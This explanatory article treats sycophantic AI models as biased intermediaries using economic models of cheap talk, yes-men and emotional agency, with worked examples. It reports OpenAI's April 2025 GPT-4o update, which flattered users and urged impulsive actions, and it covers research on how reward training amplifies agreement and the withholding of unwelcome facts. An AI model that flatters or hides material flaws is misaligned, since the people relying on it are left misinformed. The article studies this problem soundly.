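# Sycophantic AI models as intermediaries biased toward the receiver

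## How a developer's report reaches a person through a model

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to give answers that please a person or agree with them, at the expense of what the evidence supports. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company that builds one may decide that people should hear unwelcome facts, but they would hear them through the model, not directly from the company. Information therefore passes from the developer to the model to the person. Economists who study such chains among people call the three parties the sender, the intermediary and the receiver.

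Suppose a person pastes a business plan for a café into a chatbot and asks whether it is sound. The plan only breaks even if a third of all customers take out a monthly subscription. The model's developer wants flaws like that reported, but the model praises the branding and wishes the person luck without mentioning the problem.

On paper, developers want the flaws reported. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic both describe sycophancy as a fault in models in their published documents on model behaviour. OpenAI presents it mainly as a failure of accuracy, and Anthropic as a failure of character in a trusted conversation partner. As Ye and colleagues read the documents, neither company deals clearly with subtler forms, such as leaving out awkward information.

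Economists wrote most of the theory about people, such as prosecutors facing judges or applicants facing employers, and applying it to a language model is an inference. The main difficulty is that the sender in the standard economic models knows the facts and sends a message about them, whereas a chatbot's developer never sees the café plan. The developer instead supplies a disclosure policy, a rule for which report the model should give in which circumstances, and the model both assesses the plan and reports on it. The comparison still works if "the developer's report" means the assessment that the policy calls for and that the model is able to make. Anything in that assessment that doesn't reach the screen has been lost in the chain.

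### Training on human ratings and the approval payoff

Developers commonly finish a model's training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from those choices to give any answer a score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal end point of this process as

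$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before this stage, $r$ is the score, and $\beta$ is how hard the developer optimises. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

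Suppose the model used to praise a flawed plan 30% of the time, and praise always scores one point more than criticism. With $\beta=1$, the odds of praise rise by a factor of about 2.7, so the model now praises the plan 54% of the time. With $\beta=3$, it does so 90% of the time. If criticism scored higher, the same formula would make praise less frequent.

One can therefore treat the trained model as if it had an approval payoff, meaning that its answers tend to maximise how pleased the person is with a report. The term describes a pattern in the answers and implies nothing about the model's inner wishes. Ye and colleagues also treat sycophancy as a pattern in outputs, on the grounds that most experiments cannot observe intent.

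*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that made user approval part of a model's training objective. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on an answer, and added its prediction to the usual scores for helpfulness and safety. Users put hearts on only about one message in a thousand, but giving this prediction the heaviest weighting raised the rate of hearts by 28% in a live test. The model's tone also became bubblier, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When the training was pushed too far, the model kept adding sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!" to its answers.

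Ordinary ratings favour agreement less consistently. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user leans toward a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. Selecting the best-scoring of several replies made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

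Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers, and 88.7% agreed that learning from preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. The preference data are less clear-cut. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded three large sets of human comparisons for how far each answer validated the user. People preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The most common result was a tie, with both answers equally validating, and much of the preference for validation occurred where agreeing with the user was right.

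The same team found that grading instructions for an AI judge, meant to promote values like supportiveness, sometimes directly rewarded validation. They also found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces sycophancy in a student model to the teacher models that generated its preference data, although no training example was openly sycophantic.

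None of this rules out treating the model as an intermediary biased toward the receiver, since a model biased toward pleasing people gives the same answers whatever caused the bias. But the size of the bias has to be measured, because knowing that a model was trained on human ratings isn't enough to determine it.

### Three ways to be on the person's side

"Biased toward the receiver" can mean that the model shares the person's interests, that it agrees with the person's stated opinion, or that it protects the person's feelings. When the person has money at stake, agreeing with them or protecting their feelings can work against their interests.

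A model that shares the person's interests ranks outcomes as the person would if they knew the facts. The café owner would rather lose an afternoon's good mood than their savings, so this model reports the flaw. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show why such a speaker is believable. Their job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, and the firm has one demanding job and one easy one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the firm can take her at her word. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, states the general result: when the two sides have common interests, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything. (There is always another in which the listener ignores whatever comes, so shared interests permit full communication without quite guaranteeing it.)

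A model may instead agree with the person's stated opinion. If the person writes "I think this is brilliant", the model calls it brilliant, and if they write "I have a bad feeling about this", the model finds problems. Such a report repeats the person's own opinion and adds no information about the café. Canice Prendergast's economic model of yes-men concerns a version of this case. Agreement does no damage when the person is right, which is why Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy.

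A model that protects feelings reassures the person with the bad feeling, but it would reassure anyone, since good news about one's own plan is nearly always more pleasant than bad. Farrell and Rabin describe a parallel case, in which Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, so the firm learns nothing from her claim to high ability. Crawford and Sobel's classic model covers the cases between this one and their earlier Sally example.

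Bias toward the person's interests is harmless to them by definition. Bias toward their opinion or their plan is harmless only if the opinion happens to be correct or the plan happens to be good.

The distinction between opinions and feelings has some empirical support. Ye and colleagues sorted 70 papers by whether the model defers to the user's positions or to the user as a person, and they cite work by Vennemeyer and colleagues showing that researchers can steer agreement and praise separately inside a model. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic of the models covered by SycEval, which tests whether a model gives in to factual pushback, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests for validation and indirectness in personal advice. The experts in the survey also judged the two kinds differently. On a scale from −3 to +3, they gave subtle deference to a user's positions an average of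 1.20, but subtle deference to the user as a person, which includes leaving out hurtful feedback, only 0.14. The silent café review belongs in that second category, and many experts wouldn't call it sycophancy at all.

### The vocabulary, with numbers

Before asking, the café owner thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is sound. This belief is the prior, and the belief after reading the answer is the posterior. To keep the arithmetic short, let the only possible reports be "sound" and "flawed".

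The answer is cheap talk if it cannot be verified, binds nobody and has no direct effect on the model's payoff. A chatbot's verdict on a plan fits this definition fairly well, because the model can produce praise as easily as criticism. It fits less well if raters reward pleasant wording regardless of what it leads them to believe, because the wording then affects the payoff directly.

Commitment is the opposite condition, in which someone fixes in advance how reports will depend on the facts, and others can observe that choice. A developer that publishes a disclosure policy is trying to commit, but it succeeds only to the extent that the model follows the policy and people can tell that it does. Economists have separately worked out what happens when a committed sender must communicate through a mediator.

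Suppose the developer's policy is to report "sound" for sound plans and "flawed" for flawed ones, but the model changes half of the "flawed" reports to "sound". The resulting reports are a garbling, or blurred version, of the original signal. In *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, Liang (2022) presents Blackwell's standard result that someone who sees only the garbled version can never do better on average than someone who sees the original, whatever decision they face.

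That result takes the original signal as given, but blurring the signal sometimes changes what the sender is willing to report. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2024) gives an example in which a sender who would misreport if talking directly to the receiver will report truthfully to a mediator who scrambles messages at a known rate, and both sender and receiver gain. That mediator has no stake in the outcome, whereas a model with an approval payoff behaves as if it has one.

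Informativeness is how much the reports reduce the person's error. One measure is the expected squared error, which is the average squared gap between the person's belief and the truth (counting sound as 1 and flawed as 0). Another is mutual information, which is the amount of uncertainty the report removes, measured in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

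| Model reports a flaw | "Sound" appears | Belief after "sound" | Belief after "flawed" | Average belief | Expected squared error | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0 | 0.97 bits |
| Half the time | 80% | 75% | 0% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.32 bits |
| Never | 100% | 60% | never arises | 60% | 0.24 | 0 bits |

Hiding half of the flaws destroys about 62% of the information measured by squared error, or 67% measured in bits. The loss is more than half because honest reports of "sound" also lose value when the person can't tell them from flattering ones. The bottom row shows collapse, where the model gives the same pleasing report whatever the facts.

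### Why flattery cannot raise a rational person's average belief

The average belief is 60% in every row. This holds for any reporting rule, provided that the person knows the rule and updates correctly. Write $S$ for "the plan is sound" and $m$ for the report:

$$\sum_m P(m)\,P(S\mid m)=\sum_m P(S \text{ and } m)$$
$$=P(S)$$

The first line uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second adds up all the ways the plan can be sound. Liang gives the intuition by asking why you haven't already changed your mind if you expect more information to change it in a particular direction. When a model praises more often, its praise is weaker evidence that the plan is sound, and the two effects cancel exactly.

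But the rule only fixes the average belief, and people act on the belief they hold after a particular report. Suppose the café owner will sign the lease only if they think the chance of success is at least 70%. With honest reports, they sign 60% of the time. When the model hides half of the flaws, they sign 80% of the time, because a report of "sound" still leaves them with a belief of 75%. When the model hides all the flaws, they never sign, because "sound" leaves them at 60%. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) makes this point with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and knows exactly how the prosecutor designs his investigations, but still convicts 60% of defendants.

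The condition that the person knows the rule matters even more. A person who mistakes the half-flattering model for an honest one fully believes every report of "sound", and their average belief rises from 60% to 80%.

The average also depends on whose probabilities one uses. If only 30% of such plans are actually sound, honest reports would lower the café owner's average belief across those plans from 60% to 30%, while the half-flattering model would lower it only to about 49%, still well above the true rate. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (2016) works out which beliefs a sender can bring about when sender and receiver start from different priors.

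Any chain of this kind raises the questions of how much of the developer's information gets through the model, measured in squared error or bits, and when the developer's disclosure policy collapses. After a collapse, every café plan comes back "sound", so the person learns nothing from the word.

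## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the theory of yes-men

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that broke its own published rule against flattery, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published two accounts of what had gone wrong, which show in unusual detail how a model can end up giving people different answers from the ones its developer intended.

The rule is in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The version OpenAI (2025) issued two weeks earlier illustrates the rule with sample exchanges. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room, and the poem doesn't have the traditional 5-7-5 syllables. A reply that only praises the poem violates the rule. The acceptable reply is just as warm but mentions the syllables and suggests an improvement. In another, a user asks whether the model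 prefers the current president or the former one, and the reply "I like whichever president you like!" also violates the rule.

The October 2025 edition from OpenAI (2025) states the principle behind such examples. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model should not change its stance solely to agree. Someone who asks for criticism should get a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". By default, the edition also forbids white lies and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model that noticed the café's subscription problem and kept quiet would break that last rule, which OpenAI lists under lying rather than sycophancy.

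### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. So OpenAI was already rewarding the behaviour its rules called for. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

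Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

The training formula given earlier shows how that can happen. Suppose a model praised flawed plans 30% of the time before this stage, criticism scores half a point more than praise, and $\beta=3$. Training then cuts the rate of praise to about 9%. Suppose the developer then considers two changes, each favouring praise by 0.3 points. With either change alone, criticism still scores higher, and the model praises flawed plans 19% of the time. With both, praise scores higher and the rate is 37%. These numbers are illustrative, but a developer who tests changes one at a time could easily approve both.

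OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed those impressions against the favourable test results and launched the model because users had responded well.

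The A/B test was a poor tiebreaker because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also the basis of the new reward signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to earn them in a test as well.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI found that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

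OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison criticised that post as "relatively thin" but welcomed the later, longer post, which reminded him of a good report on a service outage. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their own developers' published rules, cites the episode as a reason for outsiders to carry out such audits.

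Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's account of the April update suggests a less extreme case, in which approval was one of several aims and the model became sycophantic when approval gained weight relative to the others.

### An employee paid to agree

Canice Prendergast described a similar problem among people in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). An employee has to find something out, such as how well a new product will sell, and report it to a manager. This takes effort, so the employer wants to pay more for good work. But nobody can check the report against the truth when the employee is due to be paid. The manager has her own opinion, based on separate and imperfect evidence, so the employer pays the employee according to how closely his report matches her opinion.

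This is a reasonable scheme as long as the employee can't tell what the manager thinks. Her opinion and his findings both track the truth, so working harder brings his report closer to her opinion on average. But if he picks up a hint of her view, he can earn more by moving his report toward it, and she then learns less from him than he knows.

The distortion in this model comes entirely from how the employer pays the employee. The manager wants the truth and doesn't enjoy flattery. The employee isn't trying to spare her feelings, which is a separate motive with its own economic models.

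With a flat wage, the employee would have no reason to shade his report, but he would also have no reason to do the research. The employer may therefore offer weaker incentives than it would otherwise want, accepting less research in return for more honesty.

Applying this to a chatbot is an inference. The developer corresponds to the employer, the model to the employee, and the person who rates the answers to the manager. Like the employer, the developer usually can't check the answers that matter here, because there is no answer key for a café plan. The developer also has a reason to keep using ratings, because OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ignoring all ratings would remove the bias but also lose that information.

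The comparison with yes-men is weakest on effort, because a model doesn't need performance pay to keep working. The developer uses ratings to guide training toward useful answers. Where an answer key exists, as in arithmetic, the developer can reward correct answers directly, without the rater's opinion.

### The yes-man's report in numbers

Let $\theta$ be the truth, for example how far the café's profit will be above or below an average café's, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The model has evidence $e=\theta+\varepsilon$, and the rater has an opinion $o=\theta+\eta$. The model also receives a hint of that opinion, $h=o+\nu$, such as the remark "I'm really excited about this one". The noise terms $\varepsilon$, $\eta$ and $\nu$ are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1.

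An honest estimate weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its noise. The evidence has precision 1. The hint contains both the rater's error and its own noise, so its precision is 1/2. The prior, centred on zero, has precision 1 and appears only in the denominator:

$$E[\theta\mid e,h]=\frac{e+\tfrac12 h}{1+1+\tfrac12}=0.4\,e+0.2\,h$$

The honest estimate gives the hint some weight because the rater may know something that the model doesn't.

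A report rewarded for matching the rater instead aims at $o$. It takes the form $ae+bh$, with $a$ and $b$ chosen to minimise the average squared gap between the report and the opinion. The minimum satisfies two equations:

$$2a+b=1,\qquad a+3b=2$$

On the left of the equations, 2 is the variance of $e$, 3 is the variance of $h$, and the other coefficients are their covariance. On the right, 1 is the covariance of the opinion with the evidence, and 2 is its covariance with the hint. The solution is $a=0.2$ and $b=0.6$, so the rewarded report gives the evidence half the weight it has in the honest estimate and the hint three times the weight. Someone who takes the report at face value has an expected squared error of 0.80, compared with 0.40 for the honest estimate and 1 for a guess of zero.

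The rater's own opinion brings her error down to 0.50. Because she knows that opinion, she can subtract the part of any report that repeats it. An honest report lowers her error further, to 0.36. After the subtraction, the rewarded report leaves her with $0.2e+0.6\nu$, which is mostly noise, and her error falls only to 0.48.

Without a hint, the distortion vanishes. The model then has only $e$, which carries no information about the rater's error $\eta$, so its best guess of that error is zero:

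$$E[o\mid e]=E[\theta\mid e]+E[\eta\mid e]=0.5\,e+0$$

The best guess of the rater's opinion is now the same as the best guess of the truth, so a developer that rewards agreement in effect rewards accuracy. The table shows how the distortion depends on the clarity of the hint. Each pair lists the weight on the evidence first and the weight on the hint second.

| Noise in the hint (variance) | Honest weights | Weights when rewarded for matching | Rater's error after honest report | Rater's error after matching report |
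|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (opinion fully visible) | 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.48, 0.04 | 0.43, 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| No hint | 0.50, none | 0.50, none | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the top row, the model repeats the rater's opinion and she learns nothing. Hints also weaken the reward for finding things out that ratings are meant to provide. With no hint, having the evidence reduces the average squared gap between report and opinion by 0.5. With the hint in the worked example, that reduction is only 0.07.

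The example also supports the Model Spec's rule that facts should not depend on phrasing. If the model ignored the hint and reported only its evidence, the rater's error would be 0.33, slightly lower than the 0.36 she gets from the honest blend. She can combine the evidence with her own opinion better than the model can, because the model has only a noisy signal of her opinion.

Thumbs-up data come from the worst kind of rater in this respect, because the person who clicks the button also wrote the prompt, which often reveals what they think. Raters hired to judge other people's conversations reveal less about their own views, unless those views simply follow the user's. Memory gives the model more hints about what the user thinks. Consistent with this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile before the question increased inappropriate agreement. OpenAI said it had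 seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory broadly increases it.

### Slanting toward what the audience expects

Hiding each rater's opinion doesn't help much if the model can guess what most people believe. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied this problem for news outlets in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their theory, readers want accurate news but can't tell directly which outlets are good. Readers think their own beliefs are probably right, and accurate outlets are right more often, so readers reasonably take a report that fits their beliefs as a sign of quality. An outlet that wants to seem accurate therefore slants its reports toward what its audience already believes.

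Suppose a café owner thinks there is a 70% chance that her plan is sound. Half of all advisers are experts who are always right, and the other half are ordinary advisers who are right 80% of the time. If everyone reports honestly, experts say "sound" 70% of the time and ordinary advisers 62% of the time. If the owner hears "sound", she should think there is a 53% chance that her adviser is an expert. If she hears "flawed", the chance is 44%. An ordinary adviser who judges the plan flawed has a 63% chance of being right, but would look more competent by calling it sound.

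The owner may expect this, which reduces the benefit of saying "sound". In this example, the incentive disappears once ordinary advisers hide about a fifth of the flaws they find, because either report then leaves the owner's opinion of the adviser at 50%. The slant is only partial, but the owner still ends up less well informed, even though nobody set out to please her.

Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant when the audience later gets independent evidence of the truth. In the same example, if the owner will find out whether the plan was sound, she'll know that any adviser who got it wrong was no expert. If she again expects honest reports, an ordinary adviser who has found a flaw can expect her to put the probability that he is an expert at 35% on average if he reports it and 20% if he hides it, so reporting it is now better for his reputation.

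For chatbots, this suggests that telling raters to reward only accuracy won't be enough, because a rater who can't check the answers will sincerely judge the agreeable one to be more accurate. Timing matters too, since users can click a thumbs-up long before the café opens. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, which could help if users learn in the meantime whether the advice was good. In the same post it promised more personalisation, which in Prendergast's model could make the problem worse by giving the chatbot a clearer hint of what each person thinks.

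### How preference training amplifies a small bias

Both theories explain why ratings might favour agreement. A separate matter is how much a trained model exaggerates whatever bias the ratings contain. Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the share of raters who choose one answer over another into a difference in score. If raters choose the agreeable answer with probability $q$, its score is higher by $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Put that into the training formula, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by

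$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose raters choose agreement over an equally good correction 55% of the time, and the model agreed with mistaken users 30% of the time before training. After training, it agrees with them 44% of the time if $\beta=3$ and 76% of the time if $\beta=10$. Training has turned a ten-point preference among raters, about the largest that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for validation of any kind, into a strong tendency to agree.

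Real answers vary in more than whether they agree. Shapira and colleagues therefore work out the general condition for light training. If $p$ is the original rate of agreement, the rate at which it starts to change is

$$\left.\frac{dP(\text{agree})}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=0}=p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

where the two $\bar r$ terms are the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers. The sign of the gap between the averages sets the direction, as in their tests with public reward models. With heavy training the averages matter less, because the model concentrates on its few highest-scoring answers. A reward model that prefers corrections on average can still push a model toward sycophancy if its very favourite answer happens to be an ingratiating one.

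This kind of amplification fits both Meta's experiment with hearts and OpenAI's account, in which the primary signal had been restraining sycophancy and extra weight on user feedback likely increased sycophancy. Neither case isolates the cause as cleanly as the formula does. OpenAI, for example, changed several things at once.

### Measurements since the incident

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that behaviour problems could now block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. In March 2026 it published results from broader tests of compliance with the whole Model Spec. The later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Among earlier models, those that reason before answering had followed the rules distinctly better than those that don't, such as GPT-4o, and that gap has closed. OpenAI notes that part of the rise was expected, because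 the Spec has changed since it trained the older models. The overall score also doesn't measure how often a model flatters, since a model could follow most rules and still break the one against flattery.

Anthropic has published more specific figures for its own model, Claude. Its study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which Willison quoted in May 2026, found that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, the two subjects that stood out.

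Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory offers one possible reason. On these subjects the person rarely gets independent evidence about whether the advice was right, and in a relationship dispute the model usually hears only one side. People may also want more comfort when they raise these subjects, and the figures can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

### What the October 2026 Model Spec asks for

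OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI wants models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty here means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

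The new text addresses the approval payoff directly, warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). The model should also consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. For instance, it may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its guess about their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. This comes close to asking for a model that shares the person's interests, with a limit to prevent paternalism.

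Other new rules restrict how the model uses hints. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should not use context "merely because it is available" and should keep what a user said separate from what it has inferred. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. If they ask how the model used their context, it should answer fully and accurately. In the worked example, a person who knew how much weight the model gave the hint could discount the report correctly, though the noise in the hint would still make the report less precise.

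OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, which should now follow users' preferences more closely. Style is easy to separate from substance in theory, but someone rating an answer judges its tone and content together, so rewarding the tone people like can also reward telling them what they want to hear.

Mowshowitz considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so don't show models or readers what to do in difficult cases. But the haiku example was clear enough in April 2025, and GPT-4o became sycophantic anyway. As KIberblick notes, OpenAI says that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a caveat also in the October 2025 edition.

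## The doctor who shares the patient's feelings

Prendergast's employee slants his report because his pay depends on agreement, but a doctor may slant hers out of kindness. *Emotional Agency* (Kőszegi, 2006) models a doctor who wants only what her patient wants. The patient cares about his hopes and fears as well as his health, so she does too. As a result, she gives him worse advice than a doctor who ignored his feelings would, and on average he also feels worse.

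### Why kind advice tilts toward good news

The doctor first learns the patient's condition, $s$, which runs from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). She sends him a message, and he chooses between two treatments. He then feels hopeful or afraid, depending on how well he expects to do, and later learns how well he actually does. Her message is cheap talk, since much of a doctor's judgement is subjective.

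The patient's utility is

$$U=w\,E\big[h(s,t)\mid\text{his beliefs}\big]+(1-w)\,h(s,t)$$

where $t$ is the treatment and $h(s,t)$ is how well he does. The first term is his feeling while he waits, which equals the outcome he expects. The second term is the outcome itself. The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, measures how much feelings matter to him. The doctor maximises the same $U$, but she knows $s$ and he doesn't.

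Kőszegi assumes that good and bad conditions call for different treatments. Aggressive treatment makes sense for a cancer patient with a reasonable hope of survival, and palliative care is better for one who is dying. A recommendation of aggressive treatment is therefore good news in itself. In the same way, a café owner who is advised to sign the lease can infer that the plan is sound. We call such advice hopeful, and advice to take the other course cautious.

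If the doctor gives any weight to the patient's feelings, her recommendation is the only information that can reach him. Suppose she could recommend palliative care in a gloomy or an encouraging way. Both would lead to the same treatment, but the encouraging version would make him feel better, so she would always use it, and he would learn to infer nothing from her tone.

The doctor's recommendation is then biased too. Suppose the patient trusts her to give hopeful advice only when it is right, and she sees a case where the cautious treatment is very slightly better. Hopeful advice would barely harm his health and would cheer him up a great deal, so she gives it. He expects this, so he discounts hopeful advice. They settle at a cutoff where the comfort of hopeful advice exactly balances the harm of the wrong treatment.

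### A worked example

Suppose every value of $s$ is equally likely and the hopeful treatment is right above 0.5. With the right treatment the patient's outcome is $s$, and with the wrong one he loses the distance between $s$ and 0.5. If the doctor's advice were honest, the patient would expect an outcome of 0.75 after hopeful advice and 0.25 after cautious advice.

Now let $w=0.2$ and suppose she sees $s=0.45$. Hopeful advice improves his feelings by $0.2\times(0.75-0.25)=0.10$ and harms his health by only $0.8\times0.05=0.04$. She therefore has a reason to depart from honesty. For the advice to be stable, the cutoff $c$ has to satisfy

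$$w\left[\frac12-\frac{(0.5-c)^2}{2(1-c)}\right]=(1-w)(0.5-c)$$

The term in square brackets is the difference between what the patient expects after hopeful advice and what he expects after cautious advice, once he allows for the doctor's slant. The right-hand side is the harm to his health at the cutoff.

| Weight on feelings | Cutoff | He expects, after hopeful advice | He expects, after cautious advice | Average utility | Expected squared error about $s$ | Mutual information |
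|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.021 | 1.00 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.493 | 0.025 | 0.96 bits |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.456 | 0.043 | 0.73 bits |
| 4/7 or more | 0 | 0.38 | never arises | 0.375 | 0.083 | 0 bits |

At a cutoff of 0 the bracket equals 3/8, so the equation becomes $\tfrac38w=\tfrac12(1-w)$, which gives $w=4/7$. When $w$ is 4/7 or higher, she recommends the hopeful treatment to everyone. Her advice has then collapsed, and the patient does no better than he would without a doctor.

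The expectations in the table fall after both kinds of advice. When the doctor lowers her cutoff, she moves the best cases in the cautious group into the hopeful group, where they are the worst cases, and this lowers both averages. As the café example showed, flattery cannot raise a rational person's average belief, so the patient's average feeling always equals his average outcome. Slanted advice makes that outcome worse and therefore lowers his average feeling too. A doctor who cared only about his health would give him better treatment and more comfort.

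This argument needs a patient who understands the slant. Kőszegi also considers a naive patient, who takes every recommendation at face value. With $w=0.4$ in the example, the doctor gives him hopeful advice for any value above 0.17. His average outcome is 0.444, slightly worse than the 0.456 of the patient who understands the slant. But he expects 0.667 on average, and his total utility is 0.533, higher than even honest advice would give him, so by the formula he is better off misled. Rejecting that conclusion requires saying that false comfort counts for less than the formula allows, which seems easy to accept for a café owner who is about to lose her savings.

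### Where the tilt is largest

The doctor is more honest when mistakes are more harmful. If the wrong treatment in the example does five times as much harm, the cutoff at $w=0.4$ rises from 0.20 to 0.44. Her advice then remains somewhat informative however close $w$ gets to 1. She still recommends caution in roughly the worst 7% of cases, because if she gave hopeful advice any more often, it would make the patient feel no better than cautious advice does.

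The tilt disappears when the right choice is unrelated to the person's prospects. Kőszegi's example is a manager who tells an employee whether new software is worth learning. The answer usually implies nothing about the employee's future, so the manager can be frank. A patient's ignorance of what a recommendation implies can help for the same reason. If he has heard that doctors hospitalise people only when the results are really bad, he will feel terrible when he is sent to hospital, which makes it harder for his doctor to send him.

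If this extends to chatbots, sycophancy should impair their help with a spreadsheet formula less than their verdict on a business plan or a novel. It should also impair advice to give up the novel, since that advice conveys bad news about it.

### When the doctor can prove what she knows

Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, found that when a doctor has a test result she can show to the patient, she may be unable to withhold it, even if she is kind and the patient is frightened.

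Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005), in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, set out their model. A patient is waiting for an operation that may be low-risk or high-risk, and at first he thinks the two equally likely. Let $p$ be his belief that it is low-risk. If he is the sort of person who would rather not know, his feelings while he waits are worth

$$a\,p-b\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

The first term means that he prefers good news to bad. The second means that certainty of either kind upsets him.

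With $a=b=1$, for instance, the patient's feelings are worth 0.5 if he learns nothing, 0.75 if he learns that the operation is low-risk and −0.25 if he learns that it is high-risk. Always hearing the truth would give him 0.25 on average, so he would prefer a doctor who always kept quiet. But a kind doctor with good news will want to share it, because that raises his feelings from 0.5 to 0.75. Once he knows this, he will infer bad news from her silence, so she might as well tell him everything. Caplin and Leahy concluded that the information has to be kept "out of the hands of empathic caregivers", which here means giving it to someone neutral who can commit to silence.

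Kőszegi extends this finding to any number of possible conditions. If the patient knows that the doctor has his test result, she will certainly show it to him if it is the best one. Silence then rules out the best result, so she will also show him the next best, and so on down to the worst. The patient therefore learns his condition and chooses the right treatment.

This reasoning breaks down if she might really not have the result. She can then hide bad news by pretending not to know. Suppose again that every $s$ is equally likely, that there is no treatment to choose, and that she has the result with probability $q$. She hides every result below a threshold $v$, at which silence feels exactly as good to the patient as the truth:

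$$v=\frac{q\,v\cdot\frac v2+(1-q)\cdot\frac12}{q\,v+(1-q)}$$

The numerator combines the results she hides, which average $v/2$, with the cases where she doesn't have a result, which average 1/2. If she has the result half the time, she hides the worst 41% of results. If she has it 90% of the time, she hides the worst 24%. Even if she has it 99% of the time, she hides the worst 9%.

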